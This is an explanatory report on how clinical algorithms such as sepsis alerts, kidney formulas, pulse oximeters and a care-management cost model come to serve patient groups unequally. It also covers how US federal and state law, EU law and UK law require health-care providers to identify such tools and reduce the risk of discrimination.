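# How health-care organisations can reduce algorithmic bias in clinical decisions

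## How clinical algorithms come to treat patient groups unequally

Hospitals, clinics, practices and health systems ("providers") use clinical algorithms to help decide which patients to test, treat, refer or watch more closely. A clinical algorithm is any rule, score or model whose output informs a decision about a patient, from a paper formula to a language model. Some providers build their own, but most of these tools come from vendors, including makers of electronic health record software. One tool may score every patient a provider sees, so a flaw that disadvantages a group of patients recurs at every visit.

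A deterioration alert is a typical clinical algorithm. It runs in the background of the record system, combines vital signs and laboratory results into a score, and warns staff when a patient on an ordinary ward seems likely to need intensive care or to die. These events are uncommon. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which compared several alerts across seven hospital campuses, 4.6% of 362,926 inpatient stays included a transfer from a ward to intensive care or a death on a ward. A kidney-function formula is far simpler. It uses the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, and a few facts such as age and sex to estimate how well the kidneys filter. Doctors use the estimate to set drug doses and decide who may join a transplant list. A language model that suggests diagnoses takes a clinician's free-text notes and returns a list of possible conditions,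 often without a score, which makes it harder to check than a formula.

When a tool produces a score, someone has to choose the threshold, which is the score that triggers action. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, but also produces more false alarms. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches the observed rate of the outcome. If a tool is well calibrated, about one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% will have the outcome. A tool can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated for some of them. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (2026) describes a model that predicts death within 30 days among intensive-care patients. The model ranked patients well in every racial group, but its predicted and observed death rates differed by 2.4 percentage points among Black patients and by 3.0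 points in the opposite direction among patients of other or unknown race.

### What counts as algorithmic bias

A clinical algorithm is biased when it systematically serves some patient groups worse than others and their medical needs do not justify the difference. A tool can be inaccurate without being biased. Epic Systems, a large vendor of health record software, sells, for example, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using its second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems for *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis, but an audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major differences between groups.

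An algorithm can treat groups differently without being biased. A sepsis alert should flag older patients more often than young ones, because older patients develop sepsis more often. But recorded need is an imperfect guide to actual need. Wong and colleagues, for example, used a sepsis definition that counts an infection as suspected only when clinicians have taken a culture and given antibiotics. If clinicians tended to overlook infections in one group, that group would appear in the data to have less sepsis than it actually had.

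Uneven accuracy also doesn't always lead to unfair results, and accurate tools can still cause them. *Preventing Bias and Inequities in AI-Enabled Health Tools* (Locke, Parker and colleagues, 2022) describes a mortality model that predicts best for diseases with a well-defined course but is good enough for everyone else. The paper would call this model biased but not necessarily inequitable. Its contrasting example is the "no-show" tool, which predicts which patients are likely to miss appointments. Clinics lose money on missed appointments, so schedulers double-book these patients' slots. The patients are often Black, Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, groups that more often lack reliable transport or paid sick leave. When both patients turn up, one has to wait or both get a hurried visit. Some of these tools predicted accurately, and the harm came from how clinics used the predictions,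 which could instead have helped staff decide whom to offer a lift.

### Routes by which bias enters

Unrepresentative training data is the most familiar cause of unequal treatment. A model best fits the kind of patient most common in its training data, and some instruments are based on a narrow group. Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025) note in *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development* that the developers of the Hamilton scale, a standard rating of depression, used patients of only one sex.

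Even a well-built algorithm can go wrong if the instrument supplying its data is inaccurate. A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining red and infrared light through a fingertip and measuring how much is absorbed, and skin pigment affects the reading. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service in England had supplied to Covid patients for use at home. They recruited 903 critically ill adults in 24 intensive care units, measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer instead of inferring it from ethnicity, and compared 11,018 oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken at the same time. At the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with typical dark skin than for those with typical light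 skin.

Even an error this small matters, because patients and clinicians act on thresholds. The home scheme told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true level was 92% or lower, the share of falsely reassuring readings, those above 94%, ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin, depending on the device, and from 7.6% to 62.2% for darker skin. False alarms became rarer as skin darkened. The single accuracy measure in the current international standard did not reveal these differences, because random error dominates it and because the devices read too low at high oxygen levels, where an upward shift brings readings closer to the true level. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, proposed new tests in the draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), citing skin pigmentation as one reason. Martin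 and colleagues point out that a device with a gap of 1.5 points across a wide range of skin tones would still pass.

These were cheap home devices, and poor circulation in very sick patients may have enlarged the effect, so the exact figures do not apply to hospital monitors. Hospital data show a similar pattern, however. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* study of patients whose oximeters read 92% to 96%. The true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the White patients. A deterioration alert that uses the oximeter reading will carry the error into its score.

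Sometimes designers write race into the formula. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) explains that older versions of the kidney-function formula contained an adjustment implying that Black people have healthier kidneys than otherwise similar White people. This adjustment could have kept some Black patients from a transplant. But removing race does not always help. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) compared two versions of a disease-risk model in a population where family history was less completely reported for Black participants. The version without race underestimated Black participants' risk. They made up 66.1% of the half of the population that this version ranked as higher-risk, and 74.4% when the model included race. Whether an adjustment for race helps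 or harms patients depends on whether it brings predictions closer to their true risk.

A tool may also work where its makers tested it and fail elsewhere. Epic's sepsis model gives scores from 0 to 100. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each site had tuned the model on its own past patients. With Emory's cut-off, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Black patients accounted for 66% of the encounters at Emory and 5% of those in Oregon, so a cut-off that suits one site but not another can favour one group of patients over another.

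The last and least visible route is through the label, the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. The label may differ from what clinicians care about, because records reflect what the health system did as well as how ill the patient was. Omar (2021), in *Unabashed Bias*, retells a well-known case in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. In the data they did die less often, because they came to hospital earlier and staff treated them faster and more intensively. A hospital that relied on the score to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the treatment that produced the low death rate.

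### How developers build clinical instruments

It is hard to judge from single cases how common such weaknesses are, so Obra and colleagues surveyed 690 clinical decision instruments, the scores and calculators that clinicians look up on the website MDCalc. The median instrument has five variables, and the median development study enrolled 853 patients. A minority that makes up a tenth of a study that size would contribute about 85 patients, too few to show much about how well the instrument works for them.

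Participants were 73% White and 55% male, and Latino patients were significantly under-represented compared with the US population. Among the investigators, 71% were men, 52% worked in North America and 31% worked in Europe. Race or ethnicity was a variable in 13 instruments (1.9%). Family history was a variable in 1.4%, and it can disadvantage recent immigrants and others without a documented pedigree because the calculation counts fewer risk factors for them. In 177 instruments (26%), the outcome depended on following patients after their first visit, and 70 of these required contacting at least some patients by telephone or in person. The analysis for the Canadian CT Head Rule, which concerns patients with minor head injuries, excluded those who could not be reached. Patients without a steady telephone or transport are more likely to be left out this way.

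None of this shows that any particular instrument is biased. Obra and colleagues worked from published descriptions, not from patient data or the algorithms themselves, and they use "observed bias" only when someone has documented unequal performance. A rule derived from mostly White patients may work equally well for everyone, and they concede that the make-up of the research team is linked even more weakly to how the score performs. The US population is also a rough comparison for instruments used in many countries and for many conditions.

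Direct measurement can give reassuring results. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025) reports on a deterioration score across 1.77 million encounters, one in seven of which involved a Black patient. The score's ability to rank patients by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.831 for Black patients and 0.834 for all patients. It varied more with age, from 0.861 in the youngest adults to 0.822 in those aged 65 to 78. A survey of development studies is therefore useful mainly for deciding which tools to test first. Testing requires the tool's scores and the patients' later health, broken down by group, and outside researchers seldom get these data for a commercial product.

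### The care-management algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and closer coordination. The tool is one of the largest of its kind, and by industry estimates such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the academic hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. A score above the 55th percentile sent the case to the patient's primary care doctor, who considered whether the programme would help. The main sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015.

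The algorithm did not use race as an input. It was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims, with age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The score was a fair forecast of cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had 26% more. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

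The two results are compatible because spending reflects the care patients receive, which can differ from the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of spending was bound to understate how ill these patients were. Leaving race out of the inputs could not prevent this, because the distortion was in spending itself, the label the algorithm was trained to predict.

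The paper contains two estimates of the consequences that are easy to confuse. For the first, a simulation, the researchers kept the existing ranking but replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure measures the size of the gap, and no retrained model achieved it. For the second estimate, the researchers changed the label. They trained three new models in the same way, again without race, one each to predict total cost, avoidable cost and the number of active chronic conditions, and compared the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

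| What the model predicts | Black share of selected patients | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the algorithm selected. The patients selected this way accounted for less future spending but more future illness, which is a sensible trade-off for a programme meant to help sick people.

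The vendor then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers and the vendor replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, without changing the rest of the model, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The analysis examined which patients would be selected and did not measure whether anyone became healthier. Counting conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because a patient has to see a doctor before a diagnosis can enter the record. Still, few demonstrations of algorithmic bias identify the cause so exactly or show so directly that a vendor can remove most of the bias.

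### Why nobody answers for the result

Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain a tool's results and correct its faults. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, take two conditions for responsibility from moral philosophy: control over a decision, and enough understanding of it and its likely consequences. They conclude that nobody involved with a clinical AI system robustly meets both. The vendor knows how it built the tool but does not treat patients. The provider decides to deploy the tool without being able to examine its workings, and the clinician who signs the order cannot inspect or alter the calculation, so each party can blame another.

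According to Omar, UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business sold the care-management algorithm, responded publicly to the 2019 findings by saying that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do", and that health systems and doctors could address the gaps. Yet Optum's brochure had promoted the scores as a way to flag people "before their health becomes catastrophic", which implied that they predicted illness. Customers could not see how the tool turned claims data into a score, and Omar found it unclear whether the company had tested for bias or warned them of the risk. The company's later work on a new label shows that it had the means to investigate.

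Habli and colleagues describe a problem with passing responsibility to the clinician, which is appealing because a human makes the final decision. Doctors gain little from the tool if they work out their own answer each time, but if they accept its advice blindly, they give up the control and understanding that would make them responsible.

In the care-management study, doctors saw extra information about each referred patient before deciding on enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have made this share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%. The doctors' review left most of the bias in place, although administrative rules also shaped enrolment, so the comparison is not a clean test of their judgement.

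Health-care providers can do more about bias than their complaints about vendor secrecy suggest. Researchers used the scores and the hospital's own health records to discover that Black patients were sicker at the same score, without needing the vendor's formula. Secrecy hid the cause of the bias much more than the bias itself. Providers also decide whether to run the tool, and US anti-discrimination law places duties on them regardless of who built the software.

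## What anti-discrimination law requires of health-care providers

*Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024), 45 CFR 92.210, is the main US rule on biased clinical algorithms. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Paragraph (a) forbids a provider to discriminate through the tools it uses in patient care. Paragraph (b) requires the provider to keep looking for tools that take a protected characteristic as an input, and paragraph (c) requires it to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it finds. A court judgment of October 2025 and an HHS rule of July 2026 changed related rules, mainly for race, but not this wording.

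### Who and what the rule covers

Section 1557 applies to organisations that receive federal financial assistance. According to the law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, this assistance includes grants, property, Medicaid, payments under Medicare Parts A, C and D, and certain tax credits and subsidies. HHS added Medicare Part B, which pays for most doctors' services, in the same 2024 rulemaking. A hospital or practice that treats Medicare or Medicaid patients is therefore almost certain to be a "covered entity", and only a clinic that takes no federal money is exempt.

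A vendor has duties under 92.210 only if Section 1557 applies to it too. Some commenters asked HHS to hold manufacturers strictly liable, or to protect providers that used a tool as its maker intended. HHS refused both requests in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024), which contains the rule and a preamble explaining it. Each covered entity is responsible for its own compliance, and a provider's liability does not depend on the vendor's.

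The rule calls clinical algorithms "patient care decision support tools". HHS first proposed the term "clinical algorithm" but replaced it to make clearer that simple tools are included. The definition covers "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that a covered entity uses to support clinical decisions. Examples include a kidney-function formula and a paper flowchart for rationing ventilators in an emergency. The rule applies equally to software that advises clinicians and software that acts without them, and it also covers medical devices. Commenters pointed out that clinicians trust the Food and Drug Administration's review of devices, and HHS replied that real-world use can introduce bias into a device that has passed review.

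Section 92.210 does not apply to hospital software that has nothing to do with clinical decisions. HHS gives billing, medical coding, fraud detection, patient scheduling, supply management and staffing as examples. The scheduling exclusion covers "no-show" tools, which lead clinics to double-book patients who often miss appointments. HHS knew of research suggesting that scheduling software can result in rushed and inadequate care for poorer patients, and it invited comments on extending the rule to such tools. A clinic that double-books this way is still subject to Section 1557's general ban on discrimination in health programmes, but it has no specific duty to identify the tool or mitigate its effects.

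### The three paragraphs in practice

The ban in paragraph (a) took effect with most of the 2024 rule on 5 July 2024. HHS gave providers another 300 days to prepare for the duties in paragraphs (b) and (c), which began on 1 May 2025.

Paragraph (b) requires "reasonable efforts to identify uses" of tools with "input variables or factors that measure" a protected characteristic. This duty applies whenever the characteristic goes into the calculation, even if the provider does not suspect a problem and has not found unequal results. Very many clinical tools use age, and many use sex, so a provider that takes the paragraph literally will have a long list of mostly harmless entries. The duty is also "ongoing", so a list compiled in the spring of 2025 and never updated would not meet it. A list of product names alone would not meet it either, because the regulation refers to uses of tools, and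 one hospital may use a score to prompt a closer look at a patient while another uses the same score to ration beds.

Paragraph (c) requires providers to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk that using any tool on that list leads to discrimination. Commenters had asked HHS to prescribe particular steps, including staff training, notices to patients, requests to vendors for an assessment of their inputs, and annual reports to the government. HHS agreed that many were good practice but required none of them. It reasoned that bias cannot always be eliminated from these tools, that the tools serve important purposes in health care, and that a flexible standard better balanced the risk to patients against the burden on providers.

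The preamble illustrates the standard with the older kidney formula, which adjusted results for Black patients. A provider could comply by switching to the revised formula, which has no adjustment for race. It could also take steps to make sure staff follow proper protocols when they use the old one. How much a provider must do depends partly on the characteristic. HHS called the use of race as an input "highly suspect", whereas age is more likely to have a sound clinical purpose. If a tool uses age, the provider may only need to show that the evidence supports using it and that no discrimination results. The Age Discrimination Act permits some distinctions by age, for example where a programme reasonably needs them to operate normally.

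Section 92.210 does not give patients a right to know that a tool influenced their care. Many commenters wanted this right because patients can hardly complain about a tool they don't know about. HHS declined to add it because providers change their tools often and notices cost money. It called disclosure a best practice but warned that disclosure alone does not show compliance.

### What counts as reasonable efforts

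HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces the rule and judges each case on its facts. HHS explained that when OCR assesses a provider's efforts to identify tools, it may consider four factors, among others. The first is the provider's size and resources. OCR would expect more of a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer than of a small practice, although small practices are not exempt. The second is whether the provider used the tool as the developer intended or customised it. This could matter for tools such as Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals tune on their own past patients, because the vendor's general test results are less informative about an altered version. The third is what the vendor told the provider about inputs or possible discrimination. The fourth is whether the provider has a method for evaluating tools, such as questioning vendors, reading medical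 journals, following professional associations or reviewing complaints.

These factors are in the preamble, not the regulation. They show how HHS meant to apply the rule in 2024, and a later administration could weigh them differently without amending section 92.210.

Complying is difficult in practice because vendors disclose too little about their tools. Commenters told HHS that providers do not design most of the tools they use and cannot audit them all. HHS partly agreed, and does not require a provider to obtain a vendor's training data or other details as a condition of buying or using a tool. But if a provider doesn't know whether a tool uses a protected characteristic and has reason to believe that it does, or if it knows or should know that the tool could result in discrimination, HHS wrote that the provider "should consult publicly available sources or request this information from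 the developer". Separate federal disclosure rules for vendors were supposed to make this information easier to get.

Much therefore depends on what a provider "should know", and HHS described in some detail how providers might find out. Its 2022 proposal had named types of suspect tools, including scores for heart failure, the risks of vaginal birth after a caesarean, kidney stones, breast cancer, fractures and lung function. HHS also pointed to government advisories, peer-reviewed studies, news reports about reliable studies, and bulletins from professional bodies. After such publicity, a hospital could hardly claim not to know about the use of race in the old kidney formula. But if a proprietary model had an unpublished flaw, a small clinic that had asked sensible questions and got reassuring answers would have a good case that its efforts were reasonable.

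Relying on clinicians as a safeguard also has limits. HHS cautioned providers against substituting a tool for clinical judgement. At a professional association's request, OCR agreed to consider whether an organisation gives its clinicians incentives to follow a tool against their own judgement.

The enforcement HHS described in the preamble predates 92.210. During the Covid pandemic, OCR investigated state "crisis standards of care", the guidelines for deciding who gets treatment when there is not enough for everyone. Some excluded people with disabilities, or relied on judgments, made without an individual assessment, about how a patient would respond to life-saving care. Six states revised their standards with extensive technical help from OCR. The standards were public, so advocates could read and challenge them. Several commenters doubted that complaints would work as well for software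 that patients never see, and OCR replied that it would also open its own compliance reviews.

### The gap for proxies

Paragraph (b) covers only inputs that measure a protected characteristic, not proxies that correlate with one, as postcode does with race. HHS did not require providers to identify every tool that uses a proxy because it considered the possible proxies too numerous. It added that Section 1557 still forbids proxy discrimination and that providers should be careful with tools known to use proxies. A tool that discriminates through a proxy may therefore fall outside the duty to identify but remain subject to the ban in paragraph (a).

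Pulse oximeters show how this can happen. They read too high for patients with darker skin, but they do not belong on a list of tools that use race or color as an input, because nobody enters either into the device. A provider that built its whole programme around paragraph (b) would therefore never examine them. HHS nevertheless used oximeters as an example of a risk that providers could learn about from journals and official warnings.

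It is less clear how the rule applies to the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Its main fault was its label, future cost, which is not an input. Race was not an input either. But the algorithm did use age and sex, so a provider would have to identify it under paragraph (b), and paragraph (c) would then apply. The wording of (c) does not limit the duty to discrimination based on the characteristic that caused the tool to be identified. On that reading, a hospital that identified the algorithm because it used age and sex would also have to consider its effect on Black patients. HHS wrote that mitigation may vary with the input variable, which gives some support to a narrower reading. Because so many clinical tools use age, the broader reading would close much of the gap.

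### Tennessee v. Kennedy

The 2024 rule also defined sex discrimination to include discrimination based on gender identity. A group of states challenged this part, and on 22 October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi held in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* that HHS had exceeded its authority. The court vacated several provisions, including parts of the rules on equal access, insurance coverage and notices to patients, but these lose legal force only to the extent that they extend sex discrimination to gender identity. The vacated provisions do not include 92.210, and HHS stated in a Federal Register notice in June 2026 that the other provisions of the 2024 rule "remain in force".

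The judgment still has a small effect on clinical algorithms, because the court narrowed the definition of sex discrimination that applies throughout the rule. OCR can no longer treat it as sex discrimination when a tool serves transgender patients badly because of their gender identity. Paragraphs (b) and (c) still apply to any tool that uses a patient's sex as an input, whoever the patient is. The definition still covers pregnancy, sexual orientation, sex characteristics and sex stereotypes.

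### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

A change that HHS itself made matters far more for algorithms. On 23 July 2026 it announced that it had ended disparate-impact liability in its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, with immediate effect. Title VI forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. For some sixty years, federal regulations under Title VI also prohibited disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral practice. An investigator did not have to prove that anyone meant to treat the group worse.

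LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, summarised the provisions that HHS removed. The most important one had barred funding recipients from using criteria or methods of administration that have the effect of discriminating. HHS also removed recipients' duty to overcome the effects of their own past discrimination, and their permission to give special consideration to race to reach groups that a programme served inadequately. Removing that permission bears on whether a provider may lawfully use race to correct a biased tool.

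HHS gave mainly legal reasons. It held that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination, so the regulations had gone further than the statute. It also argued that liability for unequal results gave organisations a reason to make decisions by race, to look better to investigators. Paula Stannard, the director of OCR, said the department would not press doctors and hospitals to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". The rule followed an executive order of April 2025 against disparate-impact liability and a similar rule from the Department of Justice (2025). According to LeadingAge, HHS wrote that it would have begun the change even without the order, because disparate-impact liability raised constitutional concerns, caused confusion and made compliance more expensive.

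Before HHS issued its rule, the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, argued in *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* that the old provisions let communities challenge delayed treatment or reduced access without proving intent. It expected HHS to follow the Justice Department, and objected that the public had no chance to comment on that department's rule. HHS also issued its rule without notice and comment. On the day HHS announced it, the National Center for Youth Law published *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026), in which 60 organisations protested against a parallel change in education.

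For clinical algorithms, the critics have the stronger practical argument. The care-management tool excluded race and predicted cost accurately, but it still passed over sicker Black patients. There was no sign that its makers wanted this result, so a test of intent would probably not have caught it. HHS's worry about racial balancing has some basis, because a nervous hospital could adjust its thresholds until the groups matched, regardless of what patients needed. But disparate-impact law prohibited only harm that an organisation could not justify, so a hospital with good clinical evidence for a tool already had a defence.

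HHS said it would still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when deciding whether discrimination was intentional. It is unclear how much these disparities can prove. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about sex discrimination, the Supreme Court held that intent requires a decision-maker to have acted at least partly because of a harmful effect, not merely with knowledge of it. A hospital that finds a racial gap in a tool's performance and does nothing about it has therefore not necessarily discriminated intentionally, although its inaction could be one piece of evidence among several.

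### What the change leaves for each protected characteristic

The July rule amended the Title VI regulations, while 92.210 is part of the Section 1557 regulations. However, a neighbouring provision, 45 CFR 92.101(b), requires recipients to comply with the specific prohibitions in four other sets of HHS regulations. One of these is 45 CFR part 80, which contains the Title VI rules that HHS changed. The prohibitions that 92.101(b) refers to for race therefore no longer include the ban on discriminatory effects.

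| Protected characteristic | HHS regulations to which Section 1557 rules refer | Position on unintended harm after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Race, color, national origin | Title VI, part 80 | HHS has removed the provisions on effects |
| Sex | Title IX, part 86 | Unchanged by the July rule; the text on effects is limited |
| Age | Age Discrimination Act, part 91 | Covers effects, with exceptions for justified distinctions |
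| Disability | Section 504, part 84 | Covers effects |

Disparate impact by race may still be unlawful under Section 1557. Under the same provision, the list of specific prohibitions does not limit the general ban on discrimination. In *Schmitt v. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan* (2020), which HHS quoted in its preamble, a federal appeals court also said that Section 1557 takes only the prohibited grounds and the enforcement mechanisms from the older civil rights laws. If so, "discrimination" might have a wider meaning in Section 1557 than in Title VI. However, neither the general ban nor 92.210(a) mentions effects, and HHS has openly opposed disparate-impact claims. Providers can expect OCR to look for intent in cases about race for as long as the present policy lasts. A court could take another view, though individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under the Title VI regulations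 since the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval*.

Section 92.210 still covers race. HHS's *OCR Dear Colleague Letter on Civil Rights Protections Against Antisemitic Discrimination* (2026), issued in September, still cited Section 1557 alongside Title VI as a ban on discrimination by race, color and national origin. Providers must still identify tools that measure race and make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk. A formula that gives Black and White patients different results from the same blood test treats them differently on its face, so a challenger need not rely on statistics about its effects. The July rule mostly relieves providers of liability for tools that never mention race but harm one group through a neutral variable. Paragraph (b) can also miss these tools, whose bias is the hardest to see, so federal protection is now weakest for them.

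The law is less clear on sex than on age or disability. The July rule did not amend the Title IX regulations, but Title IX is a law about education, and its regulations deal with effects mainly in areas such as admission tests. It is therefore debatable how they would apply to a heart-attack score that misses more women than men. The age regulations forbid actions that have the effect of excluding people from a programme because of age, unless an exception applies, but the exceptions are broad enough to allow many tools that use age to predict illness.

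### Section 504 and disability

Patients with disabilities now have the most detailed federal protection. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, and HHS rewrote its regulations under that law in 2024. HHS's letter to providers, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2025), explains that under these regulations a provider may not deny or limit treatment because of stereotypes about a disability, or because it thinks that the patient will be a burden on others or that a disabled person's life is worth less. It may consider prognosis where that affects whether the treatment is likely to work, and weigh side effects against benefits.

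Another provision bars a recipient from denying someone a service, or giving them an unequal chance of getting it, by using a measure of the value of care that treats extra years of life as worth less because of a disability. For example, a hospital could not lawfully rank patients for a scarce treatment by the years of life each would gain if it counted a year with a disability as less than a full year. Two patients with the same chance of survival would get different scores, and the one with the disability could lose the place. The rule does not ban any method outright, and the same calculation might be acceptable in academic research.

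HHS linked these provisions to 92.210 in the same letter and reminded providers that the duties to identify and mitigate also apply to tools that measure disability. The law also covers some unintended harm. In *Alexander v. Choate* (1985), the Supreme Court assumed that Section 504 reaches some practices with a discriminatory effect. It did not accept that every disparity is unlawful, and asked whether disabled people had meaningful access to the benefit. A triage flowchart may fail that test if it scores a patient's response to treatment after a fixed time without allowing for a disability that slows the response.

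### State laws

Complying with 92.210 does not excuse a provider from state law, which varies widely. Section 11135 of California's Government Code forbids discrimination in programmes that receive state money, and the regulations under it prohibit methods that have a discriminatory effect, including by race. A California hospital with state funding can therefore face a disparate-impact claim that, since July, HHS would no longer pursue. The state's better-known law on AI in clinics, AB 3030, has since January 2025 required a disclaimer on clinical messages to patients written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them.

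Texas applies the same test as HHS. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids deploying an AI system with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and states that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Unlike federal law, the act also requires providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care.

Colorado's legislature went furthest in 2024, with an act that required organisations using high-risk AI to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", which included unintended differences in impact. These organisations would have had to run a risk-management programme and regularly assess the impact of their systems. But the act exempted some recommendations that take effect only if a clinician acts on them, as long as they were not high-risk. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026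 while it debated changes, so summaries of the 2024 text are not a reliable guide to a provider's duties in Colorado.

The federal government opposes laws of this kind. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and criticised Colorado's by name. The order cannot itself override a state statute; only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court judgment can. General state civil rights laws such as California's are a less obvious target than statutes written for AI.

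### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union regulates the use of the tool more closely but defines discrimination in less detail. Its AI Act of 2024 calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and a hospital that uses one a "deployer". The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale and systems that triage emergency patients. A deployer must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities when it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety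 or fundamental rights.

None of these duties depends on whether the tool takes race or sex as an input. Before first using a system for emergency triage, public hospitals, and private ones that provide public services, must also assess its effect on fundamental rights and name the groups it is likely to affect. This requirement does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, as much diagnostic software is. Under the 2024 text, the rules would apply to triage systems from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

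In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which is similar to the disparate-impact standard that HHS has abandoned for race. A provider discriminates indirectly, even without intending to, if a practice it applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and it cannot show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), a case about a civil service exam that older and ethnic-minority candidates failed more often, the UK Supreme Court held that claimants did not have to explain why the exam disadvantaged them. The same reasoning would help a patient who can show that a tool disadvantages a group but cannot see how the tool works.

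Public bodies, including National Health Service hospitals, must also have due regard to equality when they make decisions. The leading case on how this duty applies to software is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), which concerned a police force's trial of facial recognition in public places. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal found no proof that the software was biased, but it held that the force had broken the law because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The judges understood why the manufacturer wanted secrecy, but ruled that the force still had to meet its duty and could not delegate it.

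## Deciding who is responsible and listing the tools in use

Section 92.210 places its duties on the provider as a whole, so each organisation has to decide who will carry them out. Before it can test anything, it needs an executive who is accountable for the results, a committee that can refuse or stop a tool, a list of the tools in use and a way to rank them by risk. Records of this work help show that the provider made the "reasonable efforts" the regulation requires.

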